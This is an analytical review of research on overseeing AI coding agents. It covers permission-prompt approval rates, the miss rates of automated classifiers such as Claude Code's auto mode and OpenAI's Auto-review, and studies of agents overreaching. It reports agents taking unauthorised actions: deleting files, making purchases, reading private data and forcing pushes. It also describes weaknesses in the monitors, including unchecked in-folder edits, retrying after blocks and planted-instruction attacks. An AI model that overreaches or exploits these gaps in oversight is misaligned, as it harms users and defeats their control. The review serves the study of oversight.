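Anthropic hired testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

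Anthropic also ran the same commands past the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 89.6%, so in this experiment, having a person also answer every prompt would have added only 0.6 percentage points.

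The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the result (the 95% confidence interval for the testers is roughly 11.5% to 15.7%). But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that one tester in seven was careful and would have refused every such command, or that all of them were equally inattentive and each had a one-in-seven chance of stopping any given one. A company would want to know which, because in the first case it could give the careful people the riskiest work.

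Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. If the late commands had all come at the fiftieth prompt, the odds of refusal would have fallen by about 2.7% per prompt, the same rate Vance and colleagues found for unchanging Android permission warnings. The exact match is partly luck, because some of the late commands must have come well after the fiftieth prompt.

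This looks like habituation, but other factors may have contributed. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The late figure is also based on few refusals. If the rate never rose above 17%, the overall average of 13.6% implies that the late group had at most about 300 testers, about 15 of whom refused.

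Habituation within the session can't explain the starting point, though. Even early on, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### What the 13.6% leaves open

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published this result in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. It doesn't list the commands, say how many different ones it used, or report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Without that refusal rate, we can't tell whether the testers were bad at recognising danger or just reluctant to refuse anything.

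The testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who understood that a command would wipe a practice workspace might still approve it because the loss wouldn't matter. That would make the study's 13.6% refusal rate too low as an estimate for developers at work. The rate could also be too high, because people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them, and because these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful commands look routine.

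It is also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands. They are "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text but paid developers in a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI.

Willison is convinced that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he points out that it would still have missed 11% of these commands. It can miss far more with other kinds of harm. In the dangerous file tasks of *Shall We Approve?* (2026), it blocked the damaging command only 3.9% of the time.

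### Overreach by a personal assistant

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States who don't work in software supervise a simulated AI assistant for one scripted day. The assistant sorted their email, got them to the airport and tidied up their travel plans. The experiment was preregistered, meaning Yan chose the outcome measures and analysis in advance.

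The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach: it tried to call the airport to confirm the flight, buy $12 travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, announce the trip publicly, read recent bank transactions and read private messages.

Yan compared three arrangements:

- **HITL** (human in the loop): the participant allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
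- **AUTO**: a language model let eight actions run and referred ten to the participant. The ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- **POLICY**: the participant began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

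| Arrangement | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | All overreach blocked |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| HITL | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 60% |
| AUTO | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 54% |
| POLICY | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 40% |

POLICY blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than HITL (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), even though a rule can forbid a type of action before the assistant tries it. It also blocked 14.5 points less than AUTO, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

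The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under POLICY, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. For private information, a "never" rule would have stopped two cases of overreach without blocking anything the tasks required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known this when they set the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice. POLICY didn't reliably save time either when Yan included the time spent setting rules.

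The AUTO result may matter more for the design of automated checks. The model flagged every case of overreach and raised just three false alarms, but it could only refer actions to a person, and people approved 46% of the overreach. A check that only refers actions to a person can't stop more errors than that person refuses. Claude Code's auto mode normally avoids this limit by blocking the action itself.

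Participants reported feeling in control in all three arrangements, and their ratings didn't differ reliably between POLICY and the others. A company therefore can't judge how well its approval system works by asking users whether they feel in control.

### Whether writing rules made people less careful

When an overreach action reached a prompt, participants were much more likely to approve it in POLICY than in HITL. Yan warns against reading this difference as cause and effect, so it doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless at prompts. Everyone in HITL and AUTO had to decide on all seven overreach actions, while POLICY participants decided only on those that their own "ask" rules sent to them. The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never", which would leave them out of POLICY's approval rate.

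POLICY handled 46 of the 245 overreach actions without a prompt. If participants had been asked about those 46 too and had refused every one, they would have approved 133 of the 245, or 54%. That is still higher than the 40% in HITL, so missing refusals probably don't account for the whole gap between POLICY and HITL.

Setting rules may not have caused the rest. POLICY participants also saw fewer prompts and a different mix of them, and chance could account for part of the difference. In addition, 19 of the 35 POLICY participants joined after Yan stopped assigning people to arrangements at random. Yan's main result holds without them. Among participants from the initial randomised sample, POLICY blocked 25 points less overreach than HITL.

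### Why refusal was more common in Yan's experiment

HITL participants refused 60% of overreaching actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. They blocked only 6% of the necessary actions, so they weren't simply refusing everything. They also didn't have more technical knowledge than the testers, since Yan had excluded people who work in software.

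Errors were much more frequent in HITL, where seven of the 18 prompts were for overreach, than in Anthropic's test, where testers saw a single dangerous command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Suppose rarity reduced refusals as much as it reduced detection in two picture-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, with the reduction measured as a distance on the normal curve. A refusal rate of 60% would then fall to 24% or 15%, depending on which experiment is used. Rarity could in principle explain most of the gap between the two studies.

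Rarity doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, because people usually learn that targets are rare by seeing a long run of cases without one. The testers may have learned earlier, from their own use of coding agents, that prompts are nearly always harmless. If they hadn't, something besides rarity must have kept their early refusal rate low.

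The difference in tasks is a plausible explanation. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". They had nothing else to do, and in HITL they spent about eight seconds on each decision. Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study, so the prompts probably interrupted their work. Having other work to do may have made errors harder to catch, as in the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

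Yan had also given participants hints about what to look for. Before the simulated day began, everyone answered eight questions about what an assistant should do without asking. The examples included buying an optional pass, posting a public update, deleting an old record and reading private messages. Six of the seven overreach actions closely resembled one of these examples, and HITL participants approved those six only 32% of the time. The seventh was the call to the airport, which 88% of them approved. That call was also the most innocuous of the seven, so the questions may not explain the difference. Still, people who hadn't just thought about these cases would probably have refused fewer of the actions.

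The prompts were also easier to understand. They described consequences in everyday language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", and kept the technical name of the tool behind an information button, whereas users have to work out what a shell command does. How much this contributed depends on details that Anthropic hasn't published. An experienced developer doesn't need an explanation of a command that deletes the home directory, but someone who rarely uses a shell might. Even though they could read exactly what would happen, Yan's participants approved 40% of overreach in HITL.

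Stakes are a weaker explanation, because neither group risked anything real. But Yan's participants were supposed to imagine that the bank account and messages were their own, which may have made them more protective than people working in a vendor's test environment. This could explain some of the fourfold difference, but probably not all of it.

Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap. Yan's 60% is best read as what people can do when supervision is their whole job and errors are common. Developers who approve commands while thinking about something else are more like Anthropic's testers, except that the developers' own files are at risk.

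### Approval rates in real use

When Anthropic first described auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026 it gave the figure as 97%, which means refusals had fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved and proposed fewer actions that they would want to refuse.

These rates include only the prompts that people saw, and many users had chosen to see fewer. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with `python` or `node`. At some point, 62% of users had either turned off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

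This makes the 97% harder to interpret. Pre-approving routine commands should lower the rate, but the people who do so may also be the least inclined to read the remaining prompts.

Anthropic has one comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real work, where users did have something to lose. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

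The ratio between these two figures is 2.6. In the experiment, testers let through 86% of dangerous commands and the check let through 11%, a ratio of nearly 8, so the check's advantage may be smaller in practice. The comparison is loose because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because the percentages cover only sessions that already looked suspicious. Some harmful actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a user's broad rule, without any prompt for the user to refuse.

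### Why people reject plans more often

The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans is 13 times the rate for permission prompts. A plan gives developers more to disagree with, and it may also show them the things they most want to correct. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

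A plan often shows that the agent has misunderstood the task or chosen a clumsy approach. A permission prompt shows one command, which may be sensible on its own even if the overall approach is wrong. A developer who rejects many plans but almost no commands may therefore be checking the direction of the work without paying much attention to its side effects. That would be a reasonable way to get good code, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes the wrong folder.

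### Careful reviewers who approve actions freely

The survey also asked about seven types of action, such as installing packages, reading sensitive files and running destructive commands.

Sixty-four percent of respondents said they often approved at least one of these types of action without close review. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

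Developers who reviewed code closely were only slightly more careful about approving actions. Of the 105 who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of harmful action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who read diffs may also be more careful in general.

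Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve actions freely may run into more incidents, so the association doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

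The answers are self-reports, and approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake, such as when an agent repeatedly asks to run the same tests. The researchers also didn't ask which actions people had approved in advance through their settings. They kept only 203 of 583 submissions and rejected most of the others because people had completed them suspiciously quickly.

### How practitioners decide

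Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. In response to another question, about their attention in general, 70% said they pay close attention to permissions. Some respondents evidently think they can pay close attention to permissions without reading each request carefully.

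About three quarters of respondents said they check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it works only if a first glance shows that the request is unusual. A quarter of respondents said they focus on the command or the title, and someone who reads only a reassuring title may never look more closely.

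People check an agent's requests less carefully as they get used to it and when they face a deadline. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that with a job due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may have given them out of fatigue or haste.

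Most respondents (82%) were also more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. This supports the suspicion that some of Anthropic's testers approved a command they would have refused on their own machines.

Of the respondents, 62% also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% said they would never give it full administrative control. Yan's experiment suggests that people may not keep to such limits when actually asked to approve an action. POLICY participants were asked 56 times to approve a kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times.

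Refusing an action doesn't always prevent its effect. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the earlier refusals. Agents are supposed to look for an alternative when they can't do something, and the alternative is often harmless. But a logged refusal doesn't prove that the agent never did what the person was trying to stop.

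### Reports of damaged files

Public accounts of accidents show what can go wrong when a person is nominally in charge. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, the harm had happened. The rest described demonstrated attacks, or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused known damage.

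The researchers counted the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. These numbers add up to 111, so six reports must have involved both problems.

For example, when a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, the prompt was uninformative. It showed a dense line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can change almost any file the user can edit. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show.

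Even after reading the prompt carefully, the developer would have had to open the script and work out its effects for every such request. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts make users more likely to approve everything in advance. If so, some of the 80 cases of automatic approval may have resulted from such prompts.

We can't tell from the reports which arrangement is safer. There are more than twice as many cases of automatic approval as of uninformative prompts, but nobody knows how many actions ran under each. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a lost paragraph, and they have little reason to report a harmful command they refused in time.

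## What do automated checks catch and miss when they replace the human?

Many people approve almost every prompt, so even a mediocre automated check can stop more errors than they do. The best-documented example is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It missed 17% of real overreach in Anthropic's test, but 81% of unauthorised actions in an independent test with deliberately ambiguous instructions. It is much better at recognising a dangerous command than at working out whether the user agreed to it.

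### Which actions the classifier examines

Anthropic sorts actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check, as do commands the user has specifically allowed. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because developers can review them later through version control, which records earlier versions of files. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

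Auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule that allows every command beginning with `python`, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Many developers have written such rules, so for them auto mode adds a check to commands that nobody was reviewing.

The classifier got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic let it see the agent's explanations and command output, which Anthropic normally withholds. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed the least overreach but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. In the version Anthropic chose, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions and, before a command that could discard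 unsaved work, a summary of what has changed in the repository.

An agent can also delegate part of a task to a second agent. The second agent's instructions come from the first agent but look like a user's request, so everything in them would appear authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user said.

### Two stages and three error rates

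The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
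| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but lets through about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. In signal detection terms, the full check is better at telling the two kinds of action apart (sensitivity rises from about 2.9 to 3.6) but also much more lenient (the criterion moves from roughly 0 to 0.8, towards "harmless"). These sensitivity figures are probably too high for difficult cases, because the harmless actions were everyday work and most would have been easy to clear.

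A false-alarm rate of 0.4% means one needless block per 250 ordinary actions. Harmful actions are rare too, so false alarms can still outnumber correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, about five out of six blocks would be false alarms. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were harmful.

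The classifier's 17% miss rate is the most relevant of the three for overreach, because it comes from actions that agents really attempted. But it is based on only 52 overreaching actions, 9 of which the classifier missed, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%.

The 17% figure may also be too low, for two reasons. First, the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, the classifier had somewhat more trouble with the ones that people missed. Second, Anthropic used the 52 cases to tune the first stage and compare designs, which tends to make results on them look better than results on new cases would. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for overreach on harmless tasks, makes the related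 criticism that the vendors' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases.

Newer versions of the classifier may do better. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, with more context and more detailed rules. But Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate for a larger sample of real overreach.

### Recognising danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a forced push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, it may treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for merging) as permission for a forced push, even though the request doesn't mention one. It may also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the classifier's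 instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The documented rules for consent are now strict. To clear a block on a forced push, a user has to name the branch; saying "you can force-push" isn't enough. The approval normally covers one action, and some blocks, such as those on sending secrets outside the organisation, stay in place whatever the user says.

A user's clear request may remove most of the protection that an automated check provides. *Ajar* (2026) measured how several defences, including auto mode, responded to proposed tool calls. Auto mode allowed every call tested when the instruction to make it was in the user's own message. This is reasonable if the user understands the request, but it doesn't protect a user who pastes in a command without knowing what it does.

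*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other automated checks could judge authorisation. The researchers kept each action the same and changed only the evidence that somebody had permitted it. For instance, a refund might be allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden after the employer revokes it. Half of the 160 test cases were authorised. Two of the eight checking systems got every case right. Three others each approved between 6 and 17 of the forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 of the permitted ones.

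At least some models can judge consent when they are given the rules and the evidence. A request like "Clean up the PR" is harder to judge because the user may never have thought about whether it included a force push. If so, a model can't work out the answer from the message, however carefully it reasons.

Adding a second reviewer can block many more valid requests than invalid ones. On another 1,215 access requests, Jing and colleagues required two models to agree before allowing a request. The second model caught the first one's only wrong approval, but also refused 171 valid requests that the first had allowed.

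### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. Repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts, but perhaps for only one decision, because approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the systems at the user's company. If so, many of these prompts will concern harmless actions, and users may learn to approve them too.

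Because the agent can try again, the miss rate for a single action may understate the risk. Suppose an agent responds to every block with another harmful attempt, and the classifier has an independent 83% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. This estimate is pessimistic because agents often find a safer approach after a block, and the classifier is likely to treat similar attempts alike.

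When a run had no user to ask, Anthropic originally ended it after repeated blocks. Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent continue with other work.

Claude Code also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a usable verdict. This is safer than letting the action run, but it means that a block isn't always a detection. In one configuration that Jing and colleagues tested, the check stopped all 80 forbidden actions but correctly refused only 22 of them. It stopped the other 58 because its answers were unusable. It also let through only 10 of the 80 permitted actions.

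### Ambiguous tasks and edits that skip the check

Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted targets, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and they compared each action with a record of what the user had authorised. Of the unauthorised actions, 81.0% went ahead (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

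Part of the problem was that the classifier never examined 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits inside the project folder. Sometimes the usual command-line tool was unavailable, and the agent achieved the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. The agent did this most often in tasks that involved cleaning up old files and other leftovers, where 92.9% of unauthorised actions went ahead.

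The classifier also performed badly on the 160 actions it did examine. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so its ability to tell them apart on these tasks was about zero.

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the workloads, and don't regard the two as contradictory. They deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, whereas many real requests are clearer. They also tested an early version, in April 2026. Still, developers do give vague instructions, and the result agrees with Anthropic's own finding that the classifier has trouble judging consent.

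### Auto-review in Codex

In OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate Codex agent reviews requests to cross the sandbox boundary, but nothing reviews what happens inside the sandbox. This reviewer receives more evidence than Anthropic's classifier, including the agent's visible messages and the output of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up itself without changing anything. It would therefore have a better chance of finding out where job abc123 came from, but planted text or the agent's own account could mislead it. OpenAI's testers found cases in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

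Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can authorise one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which can refuse again.

Trębacz and colleagues published these results in April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| Test | Result |
| :-- | :-- |
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | approved 99.1% |
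| Synthetic overreach | refused 90.3% |
| Synthetic attacks through planted instructions, three categories | refused 99.3% |
| A set of harder harmful runs | refused at least one action in 96.1% |

Some of the 0.9% of user-approved requests that Auto-review refused may have been correct refusals, since users approve harmful actions too. The 96.1% is also hard to interpret, because refusing any action in a run counts as a success, even if that action wasn't the harmful one.

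For planted instructions, the refusal rate drops from 99.3% to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of these added cases because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed. If so, the detection rate depends on how much damage counts as an error.

OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach and Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. These figures don't show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. OpenAI also gives no sample sizes, so we can't calculate the uncertainty.

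### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more context about the environment it was protecting. Across all the attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks. Anthropic cautions that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

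Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could make agents do harm. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with the permission checks turned off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test provides little evidence about what the classifier adds.

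In the same evaluation, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. The sandbox and the reviewer together therefore prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. If repeated attempts at a scenario always ended the same way, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as 4%. Willison called for more independent confirmation when the results came out. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes a test from later that month, outside the commissioned set, that got past auto mode in several of a small number of runs.

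### Why the flagged sessions don't settle the matter

In the flagged sessions from real work, the rate of severe unrequested harm was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested. These results seem to favour auto mode, but they did not come from an experiment, and the gap could be misleading in three ways.

First, some users choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more severe accidents even if manual approval makes any given task safer.

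The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions Anthropic's safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced six sessions with severe harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the rates Anthropic found, even though the amount of harm was the same. Anthropic hasn't said how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The numbers could easily differ, since, according to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

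The model that graded the harm also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. If it makes the same mistake about consent as the classifier, it will count some overreach as requested, which would hide the kind of error that auto mode tends to let through.

A proper test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and check every session, or a random sample, for harm. The existing comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it can't show how much safer or rule out that it is no safer.

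### Who gains from the new default

In March 2026 auto mode was optional. Anthropic said it was for people who would otherwise skip permission checks altogether, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October Anthropic announced a similar change for most of its Claude apps on those plans. By November 12, Claude Code's interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs with no user present still start in Manual mode, as do sessions under Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

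The default now applies to people who review commands carefully as well as those who approve them out of habit. For the habitual approvers, the case for the classifier is strong. It blocked 89% of the planted commands in Anthropic's trial, while the testers refused 13.6%. Even with a miss rate of 30%, the high end of the range from the 52 real cases, it would block far more than the testers did.

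Whether a classifier catches more than a careful human approver depends on the task. Participants in Yan's experiment, whose only job was to supervise an assistant, refused 60% of its overreach. A classifier that stops 83% does better, and one that stops 19%, as in the test by Ji and colleagues, does much worse. The comparison is rough because nobody has given people and the classifier the same ambiguous tasks.

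However, careful people would probably do better than the classifier on ambiguous tasks, which are the ones it most often gets wrong. The classifier has to infer from a few messages whether "clean up the PR" included a forced push, while the person who wrote the message can decide. But the classifier's performance doesn't decline over a long session, as the testers' did.

Anthropic says auto mode can't simply replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommends that users review those changes themselves. That advice is sound for users who will read the prompts, but users who approve them by reflex would lose the classifier's protection and gain very little.

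## Do people find an agent's errors by watching it or by reviewing its finished work?

If no prompt or automated check stops an error, a person can still find it by watching the agent or reviewing its work afterwards. In recent experiments, people who reviewed finished work noticed about half of its errors, even though errors were common and the reviewers had nothing else to do. There is less evidence about how many errors people find by watching. Experienced users interrupt a coding agent more often than new users do, but an interruption doesn't always mean that the user has found an error.

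### What users do when they stop approving actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that more experienced Claude Code users were more likely to approve all actions automatically, and also interrupted the agent more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

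Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users review each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users haven't necessarily stopped overseeing the agent, and requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default.

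The reasons for interrupting only partly support this interpretation. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, which must include cases where the agent lacked information but had made no mistake. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which may include some overreach. In 7% the user already had enough help, in 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. Claude itself sorted the interruptions, and this list of reasons isn't exhaustive.

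If we generously assume that all of the 32% were detected errors, and that the share was the same for new and experienced users, detected errors would rise from 1.6% of turns for new users to 2.9% for experienced users. Suppose also, hypothetically, that the agent made an error in 4% of new users' turns and 8% of experienced users' turns. New users would then detect 40% of errors and experienced users 36%, even though experienced users interrupt nearly twice as often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

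Interruptions can also replace refusals. With automatic approval, a developer who would have answered "no" at a prompt has to press stop instead, which raises the interruption rate even if the developer notices the same number of errors. A fair comparison would add refusals and interruptions. The study also plots automatic approval and interruptions separately, so it doesn't show whether the users who turned on automatic approval were the ones who interrupted more. The group with 750 sessions also excludes people who disliked the tool and stopped using it earlier.

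How much there is to watch depends on the task. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user may well watch one from start to finish. But the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. In agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, a human seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes misclassified them as involving a human.

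### Fewer interventions, from trust or from habit

Anthropic's customers came to interrupt the agent more often, but its own staff intervened less. Between August and December, the staff's average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats both trends as good news, because more interruptions by customers suggest active monitoring and fewer interventions by staff suggest a better agent. Both interpretations may be right, but the number of interventions can't measure how well people supervise if a rise and a fall are both taken as good signs.

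The staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes, which would justify their trust, or because they had got used to it and checked less. Interventions fell by 39%. Anthropic reports that the success rate doubled but doesn't give the rates. If it rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, and the staff could have been as watchful as ever. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and the staff were probably letting more of them pass. Even with the actual rates, the comparison would be rough, because the success figure covers only the hardest tasks and Claude judged which ones had succeeded.

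Before running an experiment on programmers, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One had examined the system's work closely at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some deliberately skipped checks on low-priority work. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, and one of them noticed this when an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

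Checking less can be reasonable when an agent improves. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks and its user catches 40% of them, so 60 get through. A better version makes 50 errors, and the user, now more relaxed, catches 20%. The detection rate has halved, but only 40 errors get through. Even if the user stopped checking, only 50 would. The user's trust is misplaced if the remaining errors are the serious ones, or if the new version has mainly stopped making the mistakes that were easy to see. The user has to check some of the work to find out whether either is true.

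### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

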